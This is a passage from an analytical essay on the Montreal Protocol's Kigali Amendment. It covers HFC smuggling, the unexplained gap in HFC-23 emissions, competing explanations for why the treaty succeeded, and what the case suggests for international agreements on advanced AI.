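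Rising emissions therefore don't prove that a country is breaking the treaty, and its emissions may not have fallen even if its consumption has. Governments can shorten the delay by requiring technicians to recover gas from old machines and reuse or destroy it, though the amendment doesn't oblige governments to do so.

### Smuggled HFCs in Europe

A country's reported consumption leaves out illegal imports. The best-documented black market for HFCs developed in the EU after its quota fell by about a third in 2018 and the prices of common refrigerants rose several-fold. Some smugglers drove undeclared cylinders across the EU's eastern borders. Other traders imported more than their quota allowed, or declared that a shipment was only passing through and then sold it inside the EU.

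Estimates of the trade differ by a factor of two. EIA compared customs records with the EU's quota and put the excess in 2018 at 16.3 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, or about 16 per cent of the quota. The European FluoroCarbons Technical Committee, which represents producers, compared exports recorded in China with imports recorded in Europe and put the figure at up to 34 million tonnes, about a third of the quota.

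Both organisations wanted tougher enforcement, and the producers were losing sales to smugglers. Trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when a trader re-exports gas or a customs officer files it under the wrong code. The producers' figure is best read as an upper limit on what that method can detect. But the method misses cylinders that neither the exporting nor the importing country recorded, so the true amount is unknown.

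The EU had set its quota well below its treaty limit, so smuggling even at the higher estimate would probably not have put it in breach of the Kigali Amendment. The smuggling mainly undermined the EU's own law and hurt the companies that obeyed it. The EU's 2024 regulation requires member states to allow for fines of at least five times the value of the illegal goods.

Countries with fewer customs officers may have more difficulty checking compliance. In KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*, campaigners warned that illegal and mislabelled refrigerants were putting African technicians at risk. At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, Cameroon presented an African proposal on illegal trade, licensing and customs officer training.

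### HFC-23, the waste gas

The largest known discrepancy concerns HFC-23, which is produced almost entirely as an unintended by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Factories make HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces two of the chloroform's three chlorine atoms with fluorine. In some molecules it replaces all three, producing HFC-23. Without controls, a plant produces 1 to 4 kilograms of HFC-23 for every 100 kilograms of HCFC-22, according to *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel. The treaty assigns HFC-23 a GWP of 14,800, the highest of any listed HFC.

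This waste will continue after HCFCs are no longer used as refrigerants, because the treaty does not limit HCFC-22 that factories turn into other chemicals, mainly the fluoropolymers in products such as non-stick coatings. Reported production of HCFC-22 for all uses rose by 15 per cent between 2019 and 2023, to about 1.18 million tonnes.

The Kigali Amendment therefore deals with HFC-23 separately. Since 2020, or since ratifying if later, each member has had to destroy the HFC-23 from its HCFC and HFC factories "to the extent practicable". Factories usually burn it at high temperature. The treaty sets no percentage, but the Multilateral Fund has taken the phrase to mean releasing no more than 1 kilogram of HFC-23 for each tonne of HCFC-22 produced.

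By their own accounts, governments are close to that standard. According to the national reports collected in TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), factories generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 and released 1,003 tonnes, about 4 per cent. But air measurements put worldwide emissions that year at about 14,000 tonnes. That equals 207 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, more than the United States' HFC consumption limit for the year.

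### When carbon credits rewarded the waste

Until the mid-2010s, many factories earned money by destroying HFC-23. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a company in a developing country received one credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent it kept out of the air, and could sell the credits to richer countries. The scheme gave HFC-23 a GWP of 11,700, so burning one tonne earned 11,700 credits.

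A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, and 300 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste, would have earned 3.51 million credits for destroying the HFC-23. At €10 each, they would have been worth about €35 million. The equipment cost a small fraction of that. In 2007 the researcher Michael Wara calculated in *Nature* that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling HCFC-22.

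A company could therefore profit by making HCFC-22 that nobody needed, or by running its plant so that more of the output was waste. The scheme's rules limited this by excluding new plants and capping the share of waste that earned credits. But in 2011 Lambert Schneider found that some plants had produced less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The EU, the main buyer, stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

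For all its faults, the scheme paid outside auditors to verify the destruction. Plants in developing countries, mostly in China, destroyed nearly 10,000 tonnes a year under it in 2010 and 2011. From 1995 to 2014, the emissions scientists calculated from air measurements differed from expected emissions by an average of only 700 tonnes a year. The large gap opened in 2015, when, according to TEAP, the market for these credits ended.

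TEAP told delegates in Nairobi that any link between the two would be speculative. A link is still a reasonable suspicion, because without credits an incinerator only costs its owner money. But China subsidized its producers for several more years, so their income fell less suddenly than the dates suggest.

### How scientists calculate emissions from the air

Stations far from any factory measure the average concentration of HFC-23 in the atmosphere, which is about 37 molecules in every trillion. HFC-23 lasts for more than two centuries, so nearly all of what factories release in a year is still in the air at the end of that year. A simple calculation for 2023 comes close to the science panel's result.

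| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rise in concentration from 2022 to 2023 | 0.97 parts per trillion |
| Weight of HFC-23 in the whole atmosphere for each part per trillion | About 12,400 tonnes |
| Net gain over the year | About 12,000 tonnes |
| Natural breakdown over the year, which new emissions replaced | About 2,000 tonnes |
| Total emissions | About 14,000 tonnes |

The panel estimated 14,200 ± 700 tonnes using a model that also tracks how air mixes between regions and heights. A satellite instrument has recorded almost the same long-term rise. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) estimates emissions in 2023 at 14,000 ± 900 tonnes, down from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 but still five times what governments had reported for 2021.

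To find out where the gas comes from, scientists need stations downwind of industrial regions. The Gosan station on Jeju Island, South Korea, records short peaks in concentration when polluted air arrives. Researchers use weather data to trace where that air has been, then calculate the pattern of emissions that would best explain the peaks. The table compares their estimates for 2023, and similar ones from Europe and Australia, with official reports.

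| Region | Emissions calculated from the air (tonnes) | Emissions reported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 900, for all of China |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | Under 10 |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | Under 10, for all of Japan |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | About 20, for 2022 |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |

The European and Australian reports went to the UN climate convention, which covers more sources than the ozone treaty, so the rows are not exactly comparable. China's gap is by far the largest in tonnes, at about 40 per cent of the worldwide total, although South Korea's and north-western Europe's reports were also several times too low.

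The regional estimates together account for only 6,100 of the 14,200 tonnes. No suitable measurements since 2019 cover Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States. These five countries reported generating only about 7 per cent of the HFC-23 that factories produced in 2023, and releasing all of it would have added just 1,700 tonnes. Much of the remainder must come from parts of China outside the range of the Gosan station, from waste that nobody reported generating, or from other sources.

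### Rival explanations for the missing HFC-23

Factories may be destroying less HFC-23 than they report. The gap grew to about 15,000 tonnes in the five years after 2014, while reported destruction in a few developing countries rose by a similar amount. If other sources are as small as TEAP estimates, HCFC-22 plants must be releasing about half of their HFC-23, not 4 per cent. Adam and colleagues conclude that countries have not destroyed as much of the gas as they reported.

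The measurements also show that much of the reported destruction is real. If factories had released everything they generated in 2023, emissions would have been over 24,000 tonnes. Frequent incinerator outages could explain a partial shortfall in destruction without anyone having invented the figures.

Another possibility is that the gas comes from sources missing from the reports. TEAP estimates that known sources of this kind emit 500–2,500 tonnes a year, including 100–1,000 tonnes from turning HCFC-22 into the raw materials for fluoropolymers. That industry has grown quickly, which makes it a plausible source. But even with these sources included, TEAP can explain only 1,500–3,500 tonnes, and it has found no industry that started up around 2015.

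TEAP depends on what companies will tell it. According to Cooling Post, EIA argued in its report *Unchecked* that industry confidentiality and poor monitoring severely limit TEAP's work, and pointed to under-reporting in Europe. This criticism weakens TEAP's case that it has identified every important source, but it doesn't show where an extra 10,000 tonnes could come from.

Chemistry in the atmosphere is a much less likely explanation. Some HFCs and HFOs break down into a compound that sunlight can turn into HFC-23. Two laboratory studies in 2025 found that this happens to very few of the molecules, and Montzka and colleagues put the total below 215 tonnes a year. Errors in the air measurements are equally unlikely, since measurements made with the same methods had matched the reports for twenty years.

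The first explanation fits the evidence best, at least for eastern China, though nobody has yet proved it for individual plants. China's government reports that only about 5 per cent of the country's HFC-23 reached the air in 2023. In September 2021, when the amendment took effect for China, the government banned producers from venting the gas. Measured emissions from eastern China fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2019 to 4,600 in 2021, but they have not fallen since and remain about six times what China reports for the whole country.

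### What the parties have done about HFC-23

The parties have asked for more information at each annual meeting since 2023. In 2024, IISD reported, they asked "relevant" countries to monitor the air and study their sources "as appropriate". Canada, the EU, Norway and Switzerland proposed a further decision in Nairobi in 2025. One delegation wanted to include a request for more detail on eastern China, but others objected to singling out a region, and the final text did not mention one.

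Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/2*, countries with HCFC-22 plants that had not yet explained how they estimate their emissions could do so voluntarily by February 2026. The parties also invited governments to report how much HFC-23 they generated, captured, destroyed and stored in 2025, and asked their experts for another update. The decision does not require governments to allow inspections of incinerators.

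TEAP's September 2026 update found that measured HFC-23 emissions had stayed at about 14,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the uncertainties could not explain the gap. KT Press reported renewed concern about HFC-23 at the Kigali meeting that November, along with calls for better estimates, reporting and monitoring.

Checking individual factories is technically possible. In a 2024 study of a fluoropolymer plant in the Netherlands, Dominique Rust and colleagues released a tracer gas at the site and measured both the tracer and HFC-23 downwind. They found that the plant's controls kept its HFC-23 emissions very low. Similar measurements near the largest plants would settle much of the dispute if governments allowed them.

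### How the CFC-11 case differed

The parties had dealt with a similar discrepancy more successfully a few years earlier. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Yet governments were reporting almost no production. The extra gas appeared to come from eastern Asia.

That July, EIA published an investigation in which Chinese foam companies admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from Gosan and a Japanese station to trace 40–60 per cent of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The parties also commissioned an expert report on the unexpected emissions, and TEAP (2019) delivered it in September.

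China's authorities inspected foam makers, seized CFC-11 and closed illegal plants. In 2021 two teams of scientists reported that worldwide CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. The violation had lasted about five years before anyone announced it, and it ended within roughly a year of the announcement.

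The Gosan station has also traced much of the missing HFC-23, so a lack of detection can't fully explain the slower response. Making CFC-11 for foam was illegal, and the producers were small, so Beijing could close them without questioning its largest chemical companies. HFC-23 comes from legal plants, and the treaty sets no numerical limit on how much they may release. To act against them, Beijing would have to challenge destruction figures it had itself accepted.

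Campaigners could also find CFC-11 by asking its buyers, but HFC-23 vented by factories has no buyers, so outsiders depend almost entirely on measuring the air. In Nairobi the parties set aside $100,000 to assess sites for new monitoring stations in and around ten locations, but the work at each site depends on the country concerned volunteering to take part.

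## Whether design or visible harm explains the agreement

The Montreal Protocol dealt with CFC-11 much more successfully than with HFC-23, so its rules alone can't explain the results. The rules alone may not explain why almost nine in ten governments accepted binding limits on HFCs either, since nobody can see the damage these gases do.

### Three explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that governments act when voters can see a harm, trace it to its cause and demand action. If so, limits should follow a shock such as the ozone hole and tighten as the evidence improves, while gases that do diffuse, invisible damage should go unregulated. In a June 2026 blog post, the researcher Florian Jehn attributes much of the speed of the 1987 agreement to the ozone hole, though he also credits the treaty's rules.

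Another explanation is that governments accept limits when substitutes are cheap and the companies that must change expect to profit, or at least to lose little. If so, limits should follow the arrival of substitutes, whichever treaty governments use, and many governments should make cuts before any treaty requires them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument of this kind in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), though he also considered the size of the benefits.

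The institutional explanation is that the treaty's rules led to the agreement. These include the trade ban, the fund, the later deadlines for developing countries and the timetable that the parties can tighten. If this is right, the same gas should get binding limits under a treaty with such rules and none under a treaty without them, and governments should accept cuts that they would not have made alone. The economist Scott Barrett's work on incentives supports this view. His *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) criticises the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol for spending their effort on emission targets and giving little thought to how to enforce them.

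The three explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different outcomes if one factor had been missing.

### HFCs in the climate treaties

Governments have dealt with HFCs under two sets of treaties, which can be compared directly. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 put HFCs in a basket with carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and two other kinds of fluorinated gas. Each developed country that joined had one limit for the whole basket, so it could emit an extra million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in HFCs if it cut the same amount from its power stations. Developing countries had no limit on any of the gases.

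Under the Paris Agreement of December 2015, each government writes its own pledge. It must submit one and report on progress, but it has no legal duty to meet the target. Many pledges cover HFCs as part of a national emissions total. Ten months later in Kigali, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, almost all of them also members of the climate convention, adopted binding HFC limits for both developed and developing countries.

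| | Kyoto, 1997 | Paris, 2015 | Kigali, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gases covered | Six kinds in one basket | Whichever each country includes | HFCs only |
| Visible harm from HFCs | None | None | None |
| Substitutes for HFCs | Few outside refrigerators and industrial cooling | On sale for many uses | On sale for many uses |
| US–China relations on climate | At odds over limits for developing countries | Cooperative | Cooperative |
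| Money for developing countries | Carbon credits and general funds | General climate funds | A fund with 25 years' practice in converting factories |
| Penalty for staying out | None | None | Trade ban from 2033 |
| Binding limits on developing countries' HFCs | No | No | Yes |

A tonne of HFC did the same harm under all three agreements, so visible harm can't explain why only one of them produced binding limits for developing countries. Supporters of the visible-harm explanation could answer that by 2016 people had seen plenty of damage from climate change in general. But most of that damage comes from carbon dioxide, so if heatwaves and floods had been enough to produce binding limits, governments should have agreed to limit carbon dioxide first.

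Kigali is easier to compare with Paris than with Kyoto. A great deal changed in the nineteen years between Kyoto and Kigali, but the substitutes and the diplomacy hardly changed in the ten months after Paris. Even the Paris comparison is imperfect, because the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed in Dubai a month earlier to work on an HFC amendment. The climate negotiators therefore had no need to set HFC limits themselves, and the lack of limits in the Paris Agreement doesn't show that they tried and failed.

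The opponents, India, China and the Gulf states, spent years arguing for using the climate convention instead, which is stronger evidence that the choice of treaty mattered.

### What else had changed by 2016

Four other changes could explain why limits that were out of reach in 1997 were possible in 2016.

- Refrigerator makers already used isobutane in 1997, but carmakers had no HFO to replace HFC-134a. By 2016 millions of cars used one, and American producers wanted a larger market for it.
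- Governments were negotiating about one group of gases and a few industries. In Kyoto they had been negotiating about energy, farming and transport at once.
- The United States and China had worked together on HFCs since 2013. In September 2016 they formally joined the Paris Agreement at the same time.
- The Paris Agreement reached the number of ratifications it needed on 5 October 2016, five days before the Kigali meeting opened. Negotiators also knew that President Obama would leave office in January.

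Momentum from the Paris Agreement can't have been enough by itself. On 6 October 2016, with the same momentum, governments at the UN's aviation body adopted a scheme to offset the growth of airlines' emissions, but they made it voluntary for its first six years. But airlines had no cheap substitute for jet fuel, so the comparison supports the low-cost explanation as well as the institutional one.

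The narrowness of the sector is the hardest of the four to separate from the treaty's design. The sector is narrow partly because a limited number of factories make HFCs. But that was also true when Kyoto's negotiators chose to group HFCs with carbon dioxide, which meant that a government that feared limits on coal had to resist limits on refrigerants too. A separate HFC treaty with no connection to ozone might have avoided this problem just as well. Nobody tried one, so no one can tell how much the agreement owes to the Montreal Protocol and how much to handling HFCs, which are easier to limit, on their own.

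The institutional explanation also does little to account for the timing of the agreement. The fund, the expert panels and the trade rules were all in place during the seven years when the parties failed to agree, so they can't explain why the parties succeeded in 2016. Better substitutes for HFCs, the American talks with China and India, and the concessions made in Dubai and Vienna are more likely reasons.

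Low cost alone doesn't explain the result either. If cheap substitutes had been enough, China and India would probably have limited HFCs on their own, as the EU did. Neither did so before the amendment, and both later set their national limits to match its dates.

### Nitrous oxide, an ozone-depleting gas outside the treaty

Nitrous oxide is the best evidence against giving the treaty's design all the credit. It destroys ozone, and it warms the climate nearly 300 times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009 A. R. Ravishankara and colleagues calculated in *Science* that it had become the most important ozone-depleting gas people still emitted. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could limit it without the broad reading of the Vienna Convention that they needed to cover HFCs, but they have never done so.

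Jehn blames the farm lobby. Most human-caused nitrous oxide comes from farming, because soil microbes make it from the nitrogen in fertiliser and manure. He compares nitrous oxide with methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting poison that farmers applied to sterilise soil. The parties agreed to phase out methyl bromide, but American farmers lobbied for an exemption wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", and the phase-out slipped by several years. Research at the time suggested there would be no such disruption, and none occurred.

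The methyl bromide case shows that unwilling users can slow this treaty down even when substitutes exist. Jehn gives no example of farmers blocking a proposal on nitrous oxide, so his explanation is plausible but rests mainly on the comparison.

A defender of the institutional explanation can reply that the treaty's rules don't fit farms. The amount of nitrous oxide that escapes from fertiliser depends on the soil, the weather and when the farmer spreads it, so governments couldn't count the gas through import licences or customs records. This is a good reply, but it limits the institutional explanation to manufactured products that governments can count, which brings it much closer to the low-cost explanation.

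The reply also leaves out nitrous oxide from industry. Plants that make adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, release it as a waste gas, much as HCFC-22 plants release HFC-23. There are only a few dozen of these plants, and destroying the gas is cheap for the warming it prevents. The parties agreed in Kigali to require the destruction of HFC-23, and they could do the same for nitrous oxide, but they have not. So a suitable treaty and a low cost are not always enough for agreement. It may matter that no chemical company would gain a new market from such a rule, whereas Honeywell and DuPont gained one from limits on HFCs.

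### What people knew about ozone in 1987

The Montreal Protocol is usually the main example of an agreement explained by visible harm. Jehn, drawing on the sociologist Sheldon Ungar, argues that the ozone hole was unusually easy to understand. People already knew from *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* what a protective shield was, and they could act on the news by staying out of the sun. But governments signed the treaty before scientists had established what caused the hole.

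| Date | Evidence or decision |
|---|---|
| 1971 | An estimate links a 1 per cent loss of ozone to 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year |
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory that CFCs threaten ozone |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays |
| May 1985 | British scientists report that springtime ozone over Antarctica has fallen by about 40 per cent |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, with a 50 per cent cut in CFCs |
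| About two weeks later | An Antarctic expedition reports high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet |
| March 1988 | A scientific panel confirms that CFCs and halons cause the hole, and finds smaller losses over the northern hemisphere |
| June 1990 | The parties agree to phase out CFCs completely |

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described the state of the science to the US Senate in Benedick (2005), *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels. The few ground-level measurements of ultraviolet light showed a decrease. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

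The dates of the expedition and the panel's report support Benedick, although he had some reason to stress the uncertainty, because it makes the agreement look more far-sighted. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, states that the 1985 paper found CFCs to blame. The paper proposed chlorine from CFCs as the cause but could not prove it.

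The public had been afraid for much longer. Sunstein writes that American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half in the 1970s because skin cancer was easy to picture and giving up spray cans was no hardship. At the time of the signing, Time's *A Breath of Fresh Air* reported that as much as 7 per cent of the ozone layer had already gone. Readers could therefore believe that the damage was under way, though the negotiators' own scientists had not yet established this.

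What moved people in 1987 is better described as a danger they could understand than as harm they could see. Nobody could identify a patient whose cancer came from CFCs, but people could connect spray cans with a familiar disease. They could make no such connection for HFCs. The closest equivalent was the campaign slogan about avoiding half a degree of warming, which was aimed at officials.

Some governments resisted even when the danger was easy to see. European governments had the same science as the American government, but for years they accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". Their voters showed little interest at first, and their chemical companies were making good money from CFC exports. Benedick recalled finding an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. An Indian diplomat told him that ozone depletion was a "rich man's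 problem" that called for a "rich man's solution".

The events after 1987 fit the harm explanation better. Governments agreed to a 50 per cent cut before the harm was proven and to a complete phase-out two years after. But substitutes were becoming available in the same years, so the proof may not be the only reason for the tighter limits.

### Sunstein on national costs and benefits

Sunstein argues that the United States largely determined the outcome of both the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols, and that it acted on its own costs and benefits. He relies on an estimate from the time by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The table gives this estimate in billions of 1985 dollars, along with the ozone losses EPA expected in each case.

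| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Acting alone would have brought the United States about $65 in benefits for every dollar spent, so the cuts were worth making whatever other countries did. Sunstein therefore concludes that the Montreal Protocol did not solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by leaving the work to others. By contrast, prominent studies of the Kyoto Protocol found that it would cost the United States much more than the country would gain.

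The same table also supports the institutional explanation. The United States had good reason to start alone, but more than 60 per cent of its benefits depended on other countries joining. If it had acted alone, the loss of ozone by 2100 would have fallen only from 50 to 49 per cent, because growing CFC use elsewhere would have overwhelmed the American cuts. Sunstein accepts that developing countries did not see the cuts as worth making without payment. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), a post on an environmental law blog, adds that the benefits so exceeded the costs that rich countries could afford to pay poorer ones not to build CFC industries.

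Payments still need an institution behind them. Barrett argues that they changed the cooperation problem. The treaty's designers had to get rich countries to keep paying for emissions cuts in poor ones, rather than to cut their own emissions. The dispute over the Multilateral Fund's latest budget is an example.

Declassified documents support part of Sunstein's account of the American decision. In May 1987 President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers put the benefits of a freeze and a 20 per cent cut at about 100 times the costs, according to the National Security Archive. The council estimated that these measures would prevent 992,900 American deaths, and that a further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700. The analysis weakened the position of those who wanted a looser treaty, including the Interior Secretary and the White House budget office.

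But the calculation can't have been the original reason for the American position. The State Department and EPA had been calling for a 95 per cent cut since at least February 1987, three months before the council's memo. They also argued that without a treaty, the courts would probably force EPA to regulate American companies alone. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers. By 24 June he had approved every option the State Department wanted. The Archive calls what happened in those six days something of a mystery, but believes the economic analysis must have played a major role.

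Other critics object to the method. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy responding to a related paper, points out that national totals are a poor guide to what governments do, because policy often depends on who gains and who loses. Daniel Magraw argued in a reply that Sunstein had played down the differences between ozone loss and climate change and relied too heavily on cost-benefit analysis.

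The HFC negotiations came after Sunstein's 2007 article and offer a test of its argument. The article includes estimates of how much national income each country would lose from 2.5°C of warming: 4.93 per cent in India, 1.95 per cent in rich oil exporters, 0.45 per cent in the United States and 0.22 per cent in China. If governments had followed these figures, India and the Gulf states would have pressed for HFC limits and the United States would have resisted, but the opposite happened. Sunstein called the estimates speculative, and later ones could change the ranking. The cost side of his argument fits the HFC case better, because American companies expected to sell the substitutes and Indian companies expected to pay for them.

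Sunstein's theory also requires that the United States weighed only its own costs and benefits, and evidence of that is hard to find. EPA's estimate of the benefits of cutting HFCs includes climate damage avoided worldwide, and the amendment's supporters in the Senate talked mostly about business. The interests of particular industries explain American policy on HFCs better than the country's total costs and benefits do.

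### Whether states agreed only to what they would have done anyway

All three explanations assume that the agreement changed what governments did. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) questioned this assumption about treaties in general. Other scholars had noticed that states usually keep their treaty promises even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that punishment hardly matters. Downs and colleagues replied that states may choose promises that are easy to keep, like a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched from Mahler to Haydn.

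They measure a treaty by its "depth of cooperation", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate this with two countries that begin with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Even the threat of permanent suspension can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

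They considered the Montreal Protocol shallow. Most reductions in CFC emissions came before countries ratified it, and James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, whose work they cited, found that the treaty had codified cuts polluters were already willing to make. They also cited a 1994 article by Barrett, who doubted that the Protocol had achieved much more than countries would have done separately.

There are two good replies. Sunstein concedes that some countries and companies may have cut early because they saw a treaty coming, so early cuts don't prove that the treaty was unnecessary. Barrett argues that a country that dislikes a limit can stay out of the treaty or leave it, and that cheating gains it no more than leaving would. A threat strong enough to keep a country in would therefore also stop it from cheating. On this reasoning, a good compliance record with few punishments may result from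 a powerful trade ban. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its CFC limits, other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that the threat worked.

Barrett also warns that governments can get every country to join a treaty by asking too little of them, so wide membership alone does not show that a treaty requires much. Nobody has to carry out a threat that works, which makes its effect hard to prove.

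The history after 1987 fits Downs and colleagues' theory better than it fits their description of the Protocol as shallow. As the parties deepened the cuts, they extended the export ban and adopted a procedure for dealing with violations. They also added funding, which plays little part in the theory.

The Kigali Amendment has so far required little of many of its largest members. The EU's own law is stricter, China was below its 2029 limit years early, and India has no limit yet. Their good compliance record is therefore weak evidence that the institution can restrain them.

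The later cuts look much deeper. Projected HFC emissions in 2050 are about four times as high without the amendment as with it. The two projections rest on different assumptions, but even half that difference would be a large departure from what countries would otherwise have done. Most developing countries face a 30 per cent cut in 2035, two years after the trade ban begins. If Downs and colleagues are right, compliance from then on will depend much more on whether members are willing to use the ban.

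The gap between reported and measured HFC-23 emissions is an early sign of what may happen when an obligation is costly and hard to check, and it is what Downs and colleagues would expect.

### Whether Kigali borrowed an institution that visible harm had built

A supporter of the harm explanation can accept that nobody saw any damage from HFCs and still argue that visible harm led to the Kigali Amendment. Governments used a fund, expert panels and a habit of cooperation that they had created because they feared losing the ozone layer. Without the ozone hole, there might have been no institution to extend.

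This objection is largely right about the fund. The parties created it in 1990, two years after scientists confirmed the cause of the ozone hole and while public concern was high. Even then the United States was reluctant, and it is hard to imagine rich countries agreeing to a new fund to limit a gas few voters had heard of.

The objection that visible harm explains the agreement is weaker for the trade ban and the flexible timetable. Negotiators wrote both into the 1987 Montreal Protocol when the cause of the ozone hole was still uncertain. Fear of skin cancer helped them, but so did low costs and American producers who wanted foreign competitors under the same limits.

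Fear helped create the institution, but it can't explain why the parties extended it to HFCs in 2016. The ozone layer was recovering by then, so the original reason for public concern was fading. The parties added the new group of gases partly because officials, companies and governments knew how the system worked and trusted it to pay.

But at Kigali, governments extended an institution they had built in 1987 and 1990, when the public was already worried. The amendment is therefore not evidence that governments would build such an institution from nothing to deal with a harm that nobody could see, though supporters of the institutional explanation sometimes treat it as if it were.

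### The explanations compared with the cases

The table sets out what each explanation, taken alone, would have led an observer to expect.

| Case | Legible harm | Low cost | Institutional design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | A limit, if fear counts as well as proven harm | A limit in the US, resistance in Europe | Unclear; the treaty was new | 50% cut |
| CFCs, 1990 | A tighter limit | A tighter limit | A tighter limit | Phase-out |
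| Methyl bromide | Unclear; few people knew of the gas | Delay, because users objected | A limit | Phase-out with long exemptions |
| HFCs in the climate treaties | No limit | A limit once substitutes were cheap | No limit | No binding limit for developing countries |
| HFCs in Kigali | No limit | A limit | A limit | Binding limits |
| Nitrous oxide from farms | No limit | No limit | A limit, unless the rules fit only manufactured products | No limit |
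| Nitrous oxide from industry | No limit | Unclear; cheap to destroy, but nobody profits | A limit | No limit |

Visible harm does not explain Kigali, low cost does not explain the outcomes of the climate treaties, and institutional design does not explain the outcome for nitrous oxide. A combination of low cost and suitable rules fits most of the rows in the table, but not industrial nitrous oxide. However, a good fit is easy to find after the event, and several entries depend on how strictly one defines the explanation. The rows are also not independent tests, because most concern the same treaty and each agreement made the next one easier to reach.

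The Kigali Amendment shows that governments can accept binding limits on substances whose harm people can't see. It doesn't show that good rules are enough, because cheap substitutes and willing producers were present too, and a single case can't show how much each factor contributed. It also leaves open whether governments would have built the Montreal Protocol's institutions if nobody had feared ozone loss.

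## What the case suggests for agreements on AI

Researchers who want governments to limit the most advanced AI have looked for precedents in older treaties, most often those on nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five arrangements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports of sensitive goods. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) adds climate, trade and public health to the list. Unlike most weapons treaties, the ozone treaty limits an ordinary commercial product that private companies make and sell, as an agreement on AI would.

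### Proposals that use the ozone treaty or its methods

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international laboratory as the only place where anyone could develop the most advanced AI. Everywhere else, governments would forbid companies to use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, that is, to build it by having computers process huge amounts of data. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per training run. Cloud-computing companies would block larger runs. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement and would share the benefits of the laboratory's research.

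Hausenloy and colleagues cite the world's shift from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology" under the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. The example shows that countries can give up a dangerous product together. But they did so by switching to another product, often from the same companies, and that product needed limits about thirty years later. Hausenloy and colleagues also don't address whether governments would agree to their plan, which is the question the ozone case could best inform.

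*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a more modest comparison, citing the Protocol as a precedent for dealing with AI's environmental side effects, such as emissions from data centres.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country regulates its AI industry to an agreed standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. The proposal is modelled on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and money laundering. The US aviation regulator, for example, can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of international standards.

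These trade restrictions would work much like Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol. In the stronger version of the plan, a country would also have to write them into its own law to earn its certificate. Enforcement would then continue unless politicians acted to stop it. American experience with HFCs supports this idea. EPA kept issuing HFC allowances in 2026 because an act of Congress required it. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major countries could start and use their trade policies to draw in the rest.

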